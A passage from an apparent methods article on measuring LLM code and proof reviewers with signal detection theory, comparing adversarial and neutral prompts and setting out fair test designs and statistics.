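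### Measures that do not depend on the base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the share of defective items, and neither does any measure calculated from those two rates alone, such as ProcessBench's score. Precision, the false discovery proportion, F1 and plain accuracy all do. When 5% of items are defective, accuracy is 94% for the neutral prompt, 80% for the adversarial prompt and 95% for a reviewer that never flags anything.

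Measures that are free of the base rate can still disagree about which prompt is better:

| Measure | Neutral | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, (*R* + 1 − *F*) ÷ 2 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ProcessBench's score, ignoring location | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| *R* ÷ *F* | 14 | 4.25 |
| Sensitivity (*d'*) | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Balanced accuracy gives a tie because it weights recall and false-positive rate equally, so a 15-point gain in recall cancels a 15-point rise in false-positive rate. This weighting suits a team that has a base rate of 50% and values catching one defect as much as avoiding one false alarm, but it suits few other teams. To choose a prompt, a team still has to combine *R* and *F* with its own base rate and how much missed defects and false alarms matter to it.

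For matched pairs, Mahmud also reports the share of designs on which a reviewer judged both versions correctly. This share doesn't depend on the base rate, and a reviewer that flags everything scores zero. GPT-4.1 scores 40.4% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 94.7%.

### Whether recall and false alarms stay the same

All the conversions above hold *R* and *F* fixed while *p* changes. That is reasonable if an experimenter mixes the same items in different proportions and the reviewer sees each one in a separate session. The reviewer then has no information about how common defects are, unless the prompt includes it.

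Besides its base rate, real work differs from a benchmark in its defects, which affect recall, and in its sound work, which affects the false-positive rate. Mahmud's reviewers, for example, had a recall of 94.4% on natural bugs and 98.2% on mutants of the same designs. At a base rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 21%, that difference would raise precision only from about 19% to 20%. If the false-positive rate doubled, precision would fall to about 11%. When defects are rare, controls that resemble real sound work are therefore more important for estimating precision than perfectly realistic defects.

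Experience with programs that detect security holes suggests that the rates often do change. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found that such detectors do far worse in realistic tests than on their original benchmarks. Some had learned features unrelated to the security holes and could not tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. A lower base rate would reduce their precision anyway, but the formula can't correct for rates that were already wrong. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* likewise reports high false discovery rates for detectors run on real projects, which could result from rare vulnerabilities, a high false-positive rate or both.

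At comment level, recall may also change with the number of defects per item. *Beyond Single Bugs* planted one, three, five or nine security weaknesses in each file and asked models to name every type present from a list of 25. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the weaknesses when there was one per file and 46% when there were nine. In Python files, recall rose slightly, from 51% to 59%. Where recall falls as it did in C, a benchmark with many defects per item would underestimate recall on ordinary files. If a reviewer with the C results also made one false comment per file, its precision on files with one defect would be 49%, but the recall from the nine-defect files would predict 32%.

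These results need confirmation with newer models and a more careful test. Precision for C is at or near 100% throughout, which is surprising for long files of public code that could easily contain other weaknesses. The published figures for Mistral Small 3.2 are also identical to four decimal places in C and Python at every number of defects, so one set was almost certainly copied by mistake.

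## What experiments on adversarial framing have found

Most experiments have found that suspicious wording makes a language model more likely to flag work, but no better at telling defective work from sound work. However, the most direct test of sceptical roles could not show whether they help a reviewer catch more defects, because the reviewer already caught every defect without them.

### Calculating sensitivity and criterion

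Signal detection theory treats a reviewer as if it gave each item a suspicion score and flagged every item above a threshold. Defective items score higher on average than sound ones, but the scores overlap. In the standard version, both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

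Both follow from recall (*H*, for hits) and the false-positive rate (*FA*, for false alarms):

d' = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*FA*)) ÷ 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer that flags the same share of defective and sound items has a d' of 0. A reviewer with a c of 0 misses defects as often as it flags sound items. It leans toward not flagging if c is positive and toward flagging if c is negative.

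These are the values for the two prompts in the previous section's example:

| Prompt | *H* | *FA* | z(*H*) | z(*FA*) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.52 | −1.64 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.04 | −0.84 | 1.88 | −0.10 |

The adversarial prompt has the higher F1 when half the items are defective, but it separates defective items from sound ones less well than the neutral prompt does. The neutral reviewer would have caught 91% of the defective items if its threshold had been lowered until it flagged 20% of the sound ones, while the adversarial prompt caught 85%.

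A lower threshold is not a fault in itself. With *p* as the base rate, *V* as the value of a catch and *C* as the cost of a false alarm, the best criterion is

c = ln[((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*C* ÷ *V*)] ÷ d'.

If a catch is worth ten false alarms and d' is 2.17, the best c is about 0.30 at a base rate of 5%, so the neutral prompt is too strict and the adversarial one too lenient. At a base rate of 20%, the best c is about −0.42, which is more lenient than either prompt. A prompt that changes only the threshold can therefore be worth using.

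The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds half an item to the number flagged and one item to the total, so 48 out of 48 becomes 48.5 out of 49. The result then depends partly on the correction and the number of items.

### Sceptics and risk managers in the backtest study

Ulesov and colleagues built 48 matched pairs of backtests, six for each of eight kinds of flaw. The flaws include testing a strategy only on companies that survived and letting information from the future leak into the data. The reviewer read each backtest either as code or as a prose description, with one of three prompts. The first prompt did not name the flaws, the second listed them, and the third added a warning that clean backtests were common.

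These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with d' and c calculated from the corrected counts:

| Prompt | Form | Flawed flagged | Clean flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | prose | 39/48 | 18/48 | 1.18 | −0.28 |
| No list | code | 35/48 | 45/48 | −0.87 | −1.03 |
| List | prose | 48/48 | 1/48 | 4.19 | −0.22 |
| List | code | 48/48 | 10/48 | 3.11 | −0.76 |
| List and warning | prose | 48/48 | 0/48 | 4.64 | 0.00 |
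| List and warning | code | 48/48 | 0/48 | 4.64 | 0.00 |

The list of flaws made the reviewer much better at the task, raising recall and reducing false alarms. Without the list, DeepSeek found every case of look-ahead in the code but only one of the six cases in which the strategy's author had prepared the data using the whole period, including the future. It seems to have needed guidance on what to look for more than encouragement to be suspicious. The warning then cut the false-positive rate on code from 20.8% to 0 without reducing recall.

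Ulesov and colleagues next changed only the role they assigned to DeepSeek, keeping the code, the list and the warning the same. The precision figures follow from the counts.

| Role | Flawed flagged | Clean flagged | False-positive rate, 95% interval | Precision at 50% | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 48/48 | 0/48 | 0–7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantitative reviewer | 48/48 | 1/48 | 0.4–10.9% | 98% | 72% |
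| Sceptical reviewer | 48/48 | 5/48 | 4.5–22.2% | 91% | 34% |
| Risk manager | 46/48 | 6/48 | 5.9–24.7% | 88% | 29% |

The sceptical reviewer and the risk manager made 11 of the 12 false alarms and caught no flaw that the auditor had missed. The risk manager also missed two flaws. The sceptic's precision was 91% on a set that is half flawed, but if only 5% of backtests were flawed, about two in three of its flags would be wrong. The auditor's precision was 100%, but if its true false-positive rate were at the top of the interval, its precision at the same 5% base rate would be about 42%.

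The auditor caught all 48 flaws, so no other role could have caught more. This makes it hard to tell whether the sceptical role changed sensitivity or only the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds false alarms but can't raise recall above 100%, so the calculated d' would drop (as it did for the sceptic, from 4.64 to 3.53) even if only the threshold moved. The risk manager did worse on both kinds of backtest, which would suggest lower sensitivity, but it missed only two flaws.

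The differences between roles are also small enough to be partly due to chance. Because the auditor flagged no clean backtests, every false alarm in another role is a change for the worse, and a sign test gives p = 0.06 for the sceptic and 0.03 for the risk manager, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Ulesov and colleagues tested the roles on only one model, with one answer per backtest. They also always included the warning about clean backtests, which may have made the sceptics flag fewer backtests.

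The sceptical role's one small advantage over the auditor was that it named the right flaw, cited the right lines and proposed a relevant fix in 45 of the 48 flawed backtests, compared with 42. But the quantitative reviewer also did this in 45, with only one false alarm, so the improvement did not require scepticism.

The choice of model affected false alarms far more than the role did. With the same list and warning, GPT-4o mini flagged 38 of the 48 clean backtests. In the previous section, the ranking of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite depended on the base rate. These two models have nearly the same sensitivity (3.3 and 3.4) but criteria of opposite sign (−0.7 and 0.6), so they differ mainly in how readily they flag.

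### Telling a reviewer how common defects are

The warning about clean backtests is a rough statement of the base rate. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested more exact statements on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. Six small open language models did the task, each before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

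Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model was already giving nearly every text the same answer. The average change in c was 1.19, while sensitivity (d') changed by an average of 0.14 in no consistent direction. In this task, stating a base rate mostly changed the model's threshold for answering "AI".

However, the models did not use the number accurately. Raising the share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% changes the odds that a text is AI-written from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds by 16 for every text. The raw models multiplied theirs by between 1.2 and 4. After post-training, five of the six overreacted, multiplying their odds by between about 40 and more than 50,000. These models also gave more extreme odds in general, which accounts for part of the increase. Wording also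 affected the factor, which dropped from about 42,000 to 270 for the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B when the sentence named the human share first.

Laubrock's models were small and were not used to find defects, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reviewers of code or papers. But the result may explain why some adversarial prompts cause false alarms. "Assume that this proof contains an error" in effect sets the base rate of flawed proofs at 100%, and a reviewer that took it literally would flag every proof.

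### Breaches, delays and violations

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested several kinds of wording on models that look for security holes. For C and C++, they used 435 vulnerable functions and a benign counterpart of each. Eight models judged every function and explained each judgment in at most ten words.

One experiment compared loss-framed and gain-framed prompts with a neutral one. The loss-framed prompt said that missing a vulnerability could lead to a damaging breach, and the gain-framed prompt said that recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms. The loss framing lowered recall by only 0.2 points on average and changed the false-positive rate by about 1 point, while the gain framing lowered both by about 25 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with breaches, so the loss framing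 adds little, whereas avoiding delays gives them a new reason to pass the code.

The warning in the backtest study removed false alarms without lowering recall, but the reminder about false alarms added about as many missed vulnerabilities as it prevented false alarms. The backtest reviewer had a list of flaws and could already tell flawed code from clean code well. The models looking for security holes could barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones, so the reminder made them pass more of both.

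A second comparison, closer to adversarial framing, tested a neutral review prompt against one that told the model to identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines. Each cell in the table gives the number for the neutral prompt first, then the number for the violations prompt. The values of d' and c are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | d' | c |
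|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73%, 92% | 63%, 92% | 0.27, 0.05 | −0.48, −1.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33%, 65% | 28%, 64% | 0.14, 0.02 | 0.52, −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92%, 97% | 80%, 94% | 0.55, 0.27 | −1.11, −1.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90%, 94% | 86%, 93% | 0.21, 0.07 | −1.18, −1.54 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52%, 68% | 49%, 64% | 0.07, 0.11 | −0.02, −0.41 |
| Llama 4 | 91%, 97% | 91%, 99% | 0.03, −0.51 | −1.34, −2.10 |
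| Mistral Small 3 | 82%, 92% | 83%, 96% | −0.06, −0.37 | −0.93, −1.60 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39%, 76% | 38%, 75% | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.29, −0.68 |

Asking for violations raised recall by an average of 16 points and the false-positive rate by 20. The criterion fell for all eight models, and none became appreciably better at separating vulnerable functions from benign ones. Measuring only recall would have made the prompt look effective, especially for Qwen3 Coder, whose recall nearly doubled.

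Across all the kinds of wording they tried, Shahriar and colleagues found that each extra point of recall came with 0.99 extra points of false-positive rate. But when d' is close to zero, the model gives the two kinds of function nearly the same scores, so almost any change in threshold has to move both rates by about the same amount. The result is good evidence that suspicious wording doesn't help a reviewer that can't do the task, but weaker evidence about reviewers that can do it fairly well. The ten-word limit may also have kept some models from working through the code.

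Some of the extra catches were probably not real ones either. GPT-5.2 was more likely to call code vulnerable when told that a principal security engineer had written it, and it flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had passed before. It identified the actual vulnerability in two of them and part of it in two more, but its explanations for the other five were wrong. In one of those five, it reported a dangling pointer that did not exist and missed the real defect, a missing check that let a malformed file crash the program. Item-level scoring still counts all nine as hits.

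### Asserting a fault and asking for a check

"Check whether this proof contains an error" and "this proof contains an error" both direct attention to errors, but only the second claims there is one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of wording on a model that judges the work of AI agents. The judge sees a record of what the agent did and can run code, query databases and open files to check the result.

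In this comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and marked which of seven or nine types of mistake a failed attempt contained. It marked far more types when told that a type of mistake was present than when asked to check for it. The effect was largest with "definitely", smaller with "likely", and smallest with "might". A claim attributed to a domain expert had more effect than one attributed to an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but claimed nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

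No answer key existed for the types of mistake, so some of the extra marks may have been correct. A second experiment used tasks with a known outcome. Brown and colleagues recorded each judge's verdict without a hint, then told the judge that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the hint overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts. On four of the five sets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

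Being able to check the work did not prevent this. In about 70% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. These judges also reversed more often when they investigated for longer, though difficult tasks may cause both.

But the hints also led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of the verdicts it had got wrong without a hint, while it reversed 18% of those it had got right. Brown and colleagues estimate that about a third of the corrections, across judges, came from a check that the judge had previously skipped, so suspicion can sometimes lead to better work. An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the harmful reversals to 5%, but it also cut the helpful ones to 12%.

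Not every model follows such a hint. In the study of security holes, Shahriar and colleagues told models that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable or as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged far more code, both vulnerable and benign, when the label was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe". GPT-5.2 did the opposite, and the "vulnerable" label cut its recall by 9 points compared with no label. A prompt that asserts a fault could therefore make some reviewers more lenient.

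### Accounts of careful work

The threshold can move even when the prompt doesn't suggest that something is wrong. Jin and Chen, for example, found that asking models for an explanation and a fix made them reject more correct programs. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that assuring models a recommendation was sound made them reject it more often.

Each of its 19 tasks asks for a restaurant that meets several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. The reviewer sees the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which is either correct or violates exactly one requirement. The excerpts always include the one that reveals the violation. Five models reviewed every recommendation under four conditions. They saw no explanation of the assistant's choice, a brief explanation, a detailed one in which the assistant checked each requirement in turn,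 or a detailed one in which the assistant also claimed to have verified the requirement that the wrong answer violates. All the reviewers were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

The pooled results below are for excerpts that did not name the restaurant they described:

| Account of the choice | Recall | False-positive rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
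| Brief | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The evidence that false alarms increased is much stronger than the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. Each row covers about 285 judgments of wrong recommendations. Going from no account to a detailed one removed about four misses and added about 60 false alarms. Because recall is so close to 100%, those four misses have a large effect on d', which would have fallen if they had remained.

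Much of the problem came from the way the task presented the evidence. About 60% of the false alarms cited uncertainty about which restaurant an excerpt described. Labelling the excerpts eliminated that objection and reduced false alarms for every model. But for the three open models, false alarms still rose as the accounts grew more detailed, with Qwen3-Next's false-positive rate rising from 25% to 65% even with labels. The reviewers sometimes treated a requirement as violated just because no excerpt confirmed that the restaurant met it. The rates for two Claude Opus models hardly changed as detail increased.

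Asking for rigour may cause the same error in reviews of papers or code, if the reviewer starts to treat anything unproved as wrong. None of these 19 tasks tests that. They also don't show whether greater suspicion would help with a defect that is hard to see, because the decisive excerpt was always in view.

### When a stricter reviewer helps

Adversarial roles make most sense for reviewers that approve too much. *Refute-or-Promote* cites work by Jain and colleagues on AI judges with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate below 25%, where correct work is the positive class. If defects are the positive class instead, these judges have a false-positive rate of 4% and a recall below 25%, which gives a d' of at most about 1.1 and a c of at least 1.2. If a prompt moved such a judge's criterion to 0 and left d' at 1.1, recall would rise to about 70% and the false-positive rate to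 about 30%. Many teams would accept that trade if defects were common or serious. The weakest reviewers on Hard2Verify, which passed nearly every flawed proof, have even more room to become stricter.

Like a hostile role, a voting rule can lower the threshold for rejecting an answer, but it does so without changing what any judge reads. Jain and colleagues used a minority veto, under which a few dissenting judges are enough to reject an answer. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the veto beat an ensemble of 14 models by a factor of two.

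A paper on adversarial review at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning offers more direct support. Of the arrangements it tested, one that used explicit disagreement had the best F1. This result favours adversarial roles, since a role that added only false alarms would have lowered F1. But the adversarial prompt in the worked example also had the better F1 at a base rate of 50%, despite its lower sensitivity. We would need recall and the false-positive rate for each arrangement to tell whether disagreement improved detection.

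Whether an adversarial role helps therefore depends on how the reviewer performs without it. The backtest auditor already had perfect recall, so it had nothing to gain from being stricter. The models looking for security holes missed many of them, but most of the models already flagged more than half of the benign functions. An adversarial role would be most likely to help a reviewer that is reasonably good at the task but too reluctant to flag, and none of these experiments tested that case.

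### Attacking the findings

An adversarial agent can also try to refute another reviewer's findings instead of criticizing the work itself. This raises the threshold for reporting a defect, because a finding has to withstand that challenge before anyone acts on it.

Combining an adversarial reviewer with an agent that tries to refute each flag can work better than using a single reviewer. Suppose the adversarial reviewer from the worked example flags 85 of 100 defective items and 20 of 100 sound ones. If the second agent rejects 8 of the 85 correct flags and 15 of the 20 false ones, the pair ends up with 77 hits and 5 false alarms. The neutral reviewer had 70 hits and 5 false alarms, so the pair has a higher d' (2.4 against 2.2).

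If the second agent instead rejected three-quarters of all flags at random, about 21 hits and 5 false alarms would remain, and precision would stay at 81%. This agent would be useless, yet it would reject 75% of the flags, compared with 22% for the useful one. The share of claims an adversarial agent rejects therefore doesn't measure how good it is.

The system in *Refute-or-Promote* tries to refute findings. Its author used it for 31 days on seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. Some agents looked for candidate defects. In the first round of review, one agent argued that a candidate was real, while two others, who saw the claim but not the argument for it, tried to refute it. A second round used more agents on both sides. The surviving candidates were then tested in practice, for example by running code that should trigger the defect, and criticized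 by a model from another company.

The system rejected 79% of candidates overall, but its procedure changed during the work because the author developed most of the rules along the way. The author also assigned the rejections to stages afterwards. On two later targets, which used the settled procedure, the system rejected 25 of 30 candidates. Overall, the first round eliminated about 63% of the candidates and the second about 42% of those left. The model from another company eliminated only about five candidates.

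Some of the surviving reports were correct. They led to four officially numbered vulnerabilities, and maintainers and standards bodies accepted several other corrections, which is stronger evidence than a judge model's approval. But there was no control arm in which agents assessed the same candidates without orders to refute them, so the results can't show that the adversarial orders made the difference. The practical tests, the second company's model, the agents arguing for each candidate or the person who checked the final reports may explain much of the result, and the system was not tested without any of them.

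The system's two best-documented mistakes also suggest that ordering the agents to refute was not enough. The agents unanimously endorsed a non-existent hole in OpenSSL, and they unanimously rejected a real vulnerability, which survived only because a person could overrule them. Nobody systematically checked the other rejected candidates, so the number of real defects among them is unknown.

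## How to design a fair test of adversarial framing

None of the experiments described so far gave an adversarial prompt a good chance to improve detection. A fair test needs defects that the reviewer finds some of the time, and a way to distinguish better detection from a lower threshold for reporting defects.

### Changing only the framing

Both prompts should use the same model version, temperature, matched pairs, output format and limit on comments. In Mahmud's test, putting the reason before the verdict raised some models' accuracy. If only the adversarial prompt asked for that order, an experimenter could mistake the gain for an effect of the framing.

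Any statement about how common defects are must also be identical in both prompts, because a stated base rate by itself shifts the reviewer's threshold for reporting a defect. "You are a sceptical referee" meets this requirement, but "Assume that this proof contains an error" implies a base rate of 100%, so it belongs in a separate arm.

A fair test needs more than one wording of each prompt. Laubrock compared models before and after post-training on 18 combinations of model and text type, using three wordings of the same question. The average change in sensitivity was similar for all three, but sensitivity fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked open models whether using a given tool was a wise choice, then reversed the question to ask whether it was a mistake. Most of the models seemed reluctant to use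 the tools, but in 4 of the 16 that got both questions this was mainly a preference for the word "No". A test of reviewers can guard against such a preference by asking "Is this correct?" in half the runs of each arm and "Is this defective?" in the other half.

### Leaving room for recall to change

A set of defects of which the neutral prompt catches about half leaves room for recall to rise or fall. If the neutral prompt catches 95%, the adversarial prompt can raise recall by at most 5 points. If the neutral prompt catches only 5%, the defects may be too hard for the model under any prompt. Similarly, if the reviewer already flags nearly all the clean controls under the neutral prompt, the test can't show much of an increase in false alarms.

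The experimenter has to choose the defects with a pilot test and then run every arm again. If the experimenter instead picked defects that the neutral prompt missed in one run and compared that run with a new adversarial one, the adversarial prompt would look better even if the framing did nothing, because some of those misses were bad luck. Mahmud's benchmark has a "Hard" set of 22 pairs that at least 6 of the 12 reviewers got wrong, and Mahmud warns that it doesn't give an unbiased estimate for those same reviewers.

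A test set chosen for difficulty also exaggerates how much a prompt would help on ordinary defects. Suppose 60% of a large pool of defects are easy (the neutral prompt catches 95% of them), 30% are middling (50%) and 10% are hard (5%). Recall on the whole pool is 72.5%. If the adversarial prompt raises recall on the middling defects to 65% and changes nothing else, recall rises by 15 points in a test on those defects alone, but by only 4.5 points on the whole pool. The experimenter should therefore record how common each level of difficulty was before the selection.

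### The third arm

To separate better detection from a lower threshold, the test needs a third arm that uses the neutral prompt but lowers its flagging threshold until its false-positive rate equals the adversarial prompt's. Suppose a test with 230 matched pairs gives these results:

| Arm | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
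| Neutral | 115 | 115 | 12 | 218 | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Neutral, lower threshold | 146 | 84 | 23 | 207 | 63.5% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial | 168 | 62 | 23 | 207 | 73.0% | 10.0% |

The adversarial prompt caught 53 more defects than the neutral prompt. A lower threshold would have gained 31 of those with the neutral wording, so only the remaining 22 suggest better detection. If the adversarial prompt had caught only 146 defects, a lower threshold could have produced the whole gain.

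Comparing d' for the two prompts is simpler but assumes that suspicion scores vary equally for defective and sound items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this kind of assumption on three models that answered factual questions and found that the scores for right and wrong answers varied unequally in all 42 conditions. If the spread of scores for sound items is 0.6 times the spread for defective ones, a difference similar to the one in that study, lowering the threshold to raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 15% makes d' fall from about 1.6 to 1.4, although the reviewer's ability hasn't changed. The third arm avoids this problem because it uses the reviewer's actual scores.

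An experimenter who uses d' should decide in advance how large a change in it matters. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses damage to buildings, classifies a result as a pure criterion shift if c changes by more than 0.10 and d' by no more than 0.10. But with 430 defective and 430 sound items, a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the standard error of a single d' is about 0.10. A smaller test can't show whether d' stayed within that limit.

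### Lowering the threshold

The most direct method is to have the reviewer in every arm score each item from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be defective. The experimenter then lowers the cut-off for the neutral prompt until that prompt flags as many clean items as the adversarial prompt did. If the reviewer reports confidence in its verdict instead, the experimenter needs to convert the scores, so that "sound" with 90% confidence becomes a 10.

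Stated confidence is often too uniform for this. In Mahmud's test, Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules. Stated confidence can also be a poor guide to which flags are wrong. In the backtest study, Ulesov and colleagues found that even among the audits in which the model was most confident, 35% of judgements on clean backtests were false alarms.

If a model's provider reveals the probability of each possible next word, the experimenter can subtract the log-probability of "sound" from that of "defective" to get a finer score than the verdict alone. Laubrock used a similar score, averaged over both orders of the answer options. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, but the scores still ranked them.

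Another method is to run the neutral prompt several times and vary how many runs must flag an item for it to count as flagged. This gives few usable thresholds if the runs mostly agree. When Mahmud ran each model five times, the number of votes required could change the verdict on only about 15 of the 228 modules. Raising the temperature makes the runs differ more, but Cacioli found that it also changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. With open models, the experimenter can also shift the threshold by altering the model's internal activations, as Dong and colleagues did.

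If no threshold gives exactly the right false-positive rate, the experimenter can average the results from the nearest threshold on each side. When reviews consist of comments, the experimenter instead matches the number of false comments per clean item. The reviewer in each arm ranks its comments by confidence, and the experimenter keeps more of the neutral arm's list until the numbers match.

### What sample sizes allow

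The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when a reviewer flags no clean items, because it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval does not have this problem. It contains every true rate that a standard test would not reject given the result. For *x* flags on *n* items, its 95% limits are

(*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) ÷ (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96.

When *x* is 0, the upper limit is 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84). The table shows what a perfect record on clean controls can guarantee if the reviewer also has perfect recall.

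| Clean controls, none flagged | Upper limit of false-positive rate | Lowest precision at a 5% base rate | Lowest precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 7.4% | 42% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 59% | 21% |
| 200 | 1.9% | 74% | 35% |
| 650 | 0.6% | 90% | 63% |

The first row describes the auditor in the backtest study.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods in simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were too narrow in nearly all of these simulations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) similarly warns about normal-approximation intervals when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

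Comparing two prompts takes more items than many benchmarks have. The next table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, rounded to the nearest five. The unpaired design gives each prompt its own items, while the paired design gives both prompts the same ones. In the paired design, the number needed depends on how often the two prompts' verdicts disagree.

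| True rates under the two prompts | Unpaired, items per prompt | Paired, items in total | Assumed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, 5% and 10% | 430 | 230 | 7.5% |
| False-positive rate, 10% and 20% | 195 | 100 | 14% |
| Recall, 50% and 60% | 385 | 190 | 25% |
| Recall, 50% and 65% | 165 | 85 | 26% |

The paired figures use a formula from Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, which can be written as

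items = 7.85 × (*D* − *δ*²) ÷ *δ*².

Here *D* is the share of items on which the two verdicts disagree, and *δ* is the difference between the two rates. Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of models from a public leaderboard. Several common calculators give the number of items per group for an unpaired test. Kotawala notes that a user who simply reduces that figure to allow for pairing gets about half the correct answer, 515 instead of 1,028 in one example.

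Running the same items again does not make the sample larger, so five runs on 48 clean controls still test only 48 controls. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error.

### Testing paired verdicts

The McNemar test compares two prompts on the same items. The pairing here is between two verdicts on one item, not between a defective item and its clean twin. These could be the verdicts behind the 12 and 23 false alarms in the example:

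| | Adversarial flags | Adversarial passes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral flags | 9 | 3 |
| Neutral passes | 14 | 204 |

The test excludes the 213 programs on which the prompts agree. If framing made no difference, each of the other 17 would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would happen about 1.3% of the time. This is the exact test's p-value. Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version for small samples because the exact test is a little too strict, and that version gives 0.8%. Treating the same counts as two separate samples gives 5.3%, so ignoring the pairing would have made the result non-significant.

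Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price method for calculating a confidence interval for the difference. The method first adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement. Here the interval runs from about 1 to 8 points.

The most important comparison is between the adversarial prompt and the neutral prompt with a lower threshold. Suppose the adversarial prompt caught 37 defects that the neutral one missed, and the neutral one caught 15 that the adversarial one missed. The mid-p value is 0.2%, and the interval for the gain in recall runs from about 3 to 16 points. But these figures assume that the two arms have exactly the same false-positive rate. Both flagged 23 of the 230 clean programs, but their true rates could easily differ by two points, and near this threshold each extra point of false-positive rate raises recall by about two points. If the two arms disagreed on 20 of the clean programs,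 allowing for this uncertainty widens the interval to roughly −1 to 20 points. The evidence for better detection is then no longer conclusive, and the test would need about 530 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size.

To include this uncertainty, the experimenter can draw matched pairs at random with replacement, find the matching threshold again in the new sample, recalculate the difference in recall, and repeat this several thousand times. Arawjo's warning about small samples matters less with hundreds of pairs.

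### Several defects in one document

A model's results on defects in the same document are correlated. It may find most of the errors in a paper on one subject and none in a paper on another. A confidence interval that treats the defects as independent will be too narrow.

The remedy is to resample whole documents. Each time the experimenter draws a document, all its defects come with it, along with the results from every arm. If the documents have clean twins, those should come too. To plan the size of a test, one can divide the number of defects by the design effect,

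1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of defects per document and *r* is how strongly results within a document correlate. Litvak's psychology test had ten errors in each of ten papers. With an *r* of 0.1, its 100 errors would carry about as much information as 53 independent ones.

When two arms are compared, *r* refers to the difference between them, and it can be large if one arm does better only on certain documents. Kotawala found an extreme case in a general-knowledge test covering 14 subjects. Separating two models required 432 questions if the questions were treated as independent, but 13,621 after allowing for subject.

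Resampling documents works poorly when there are few of them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) explains that the resulting intervals are still too narrow, and that small-sample corrections help but can't supply information about untested documents. Thirty papers with four errors each are therefore usually better than ten papers with twelve each, though both sets have 120 errors.

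### When a model scores the reviews

If a judge model decides which comments match a defect, its mistakes may differ between arms. Adversarial reviews may be longer and more confident, and judges tend to favour such writing. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on uncorrected judge scores too often reported differences that didn't exist, even when the judge agreed well with people.

People should therefore check a random sample of matches from each arm without knowing which prompt produced them. Suppose the judge marks 70% of the defects in one arm as found. In a random sample of 100 defects from that arm, it marks 72 as found, but people mark only 66. The simplest correction subtracts the 6-point difference from 70%, giving a recall of 64%. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses the same principle and also widens the confidence interval to account for the size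 of the human-checked sample.

### Reweighting to the expected base rate

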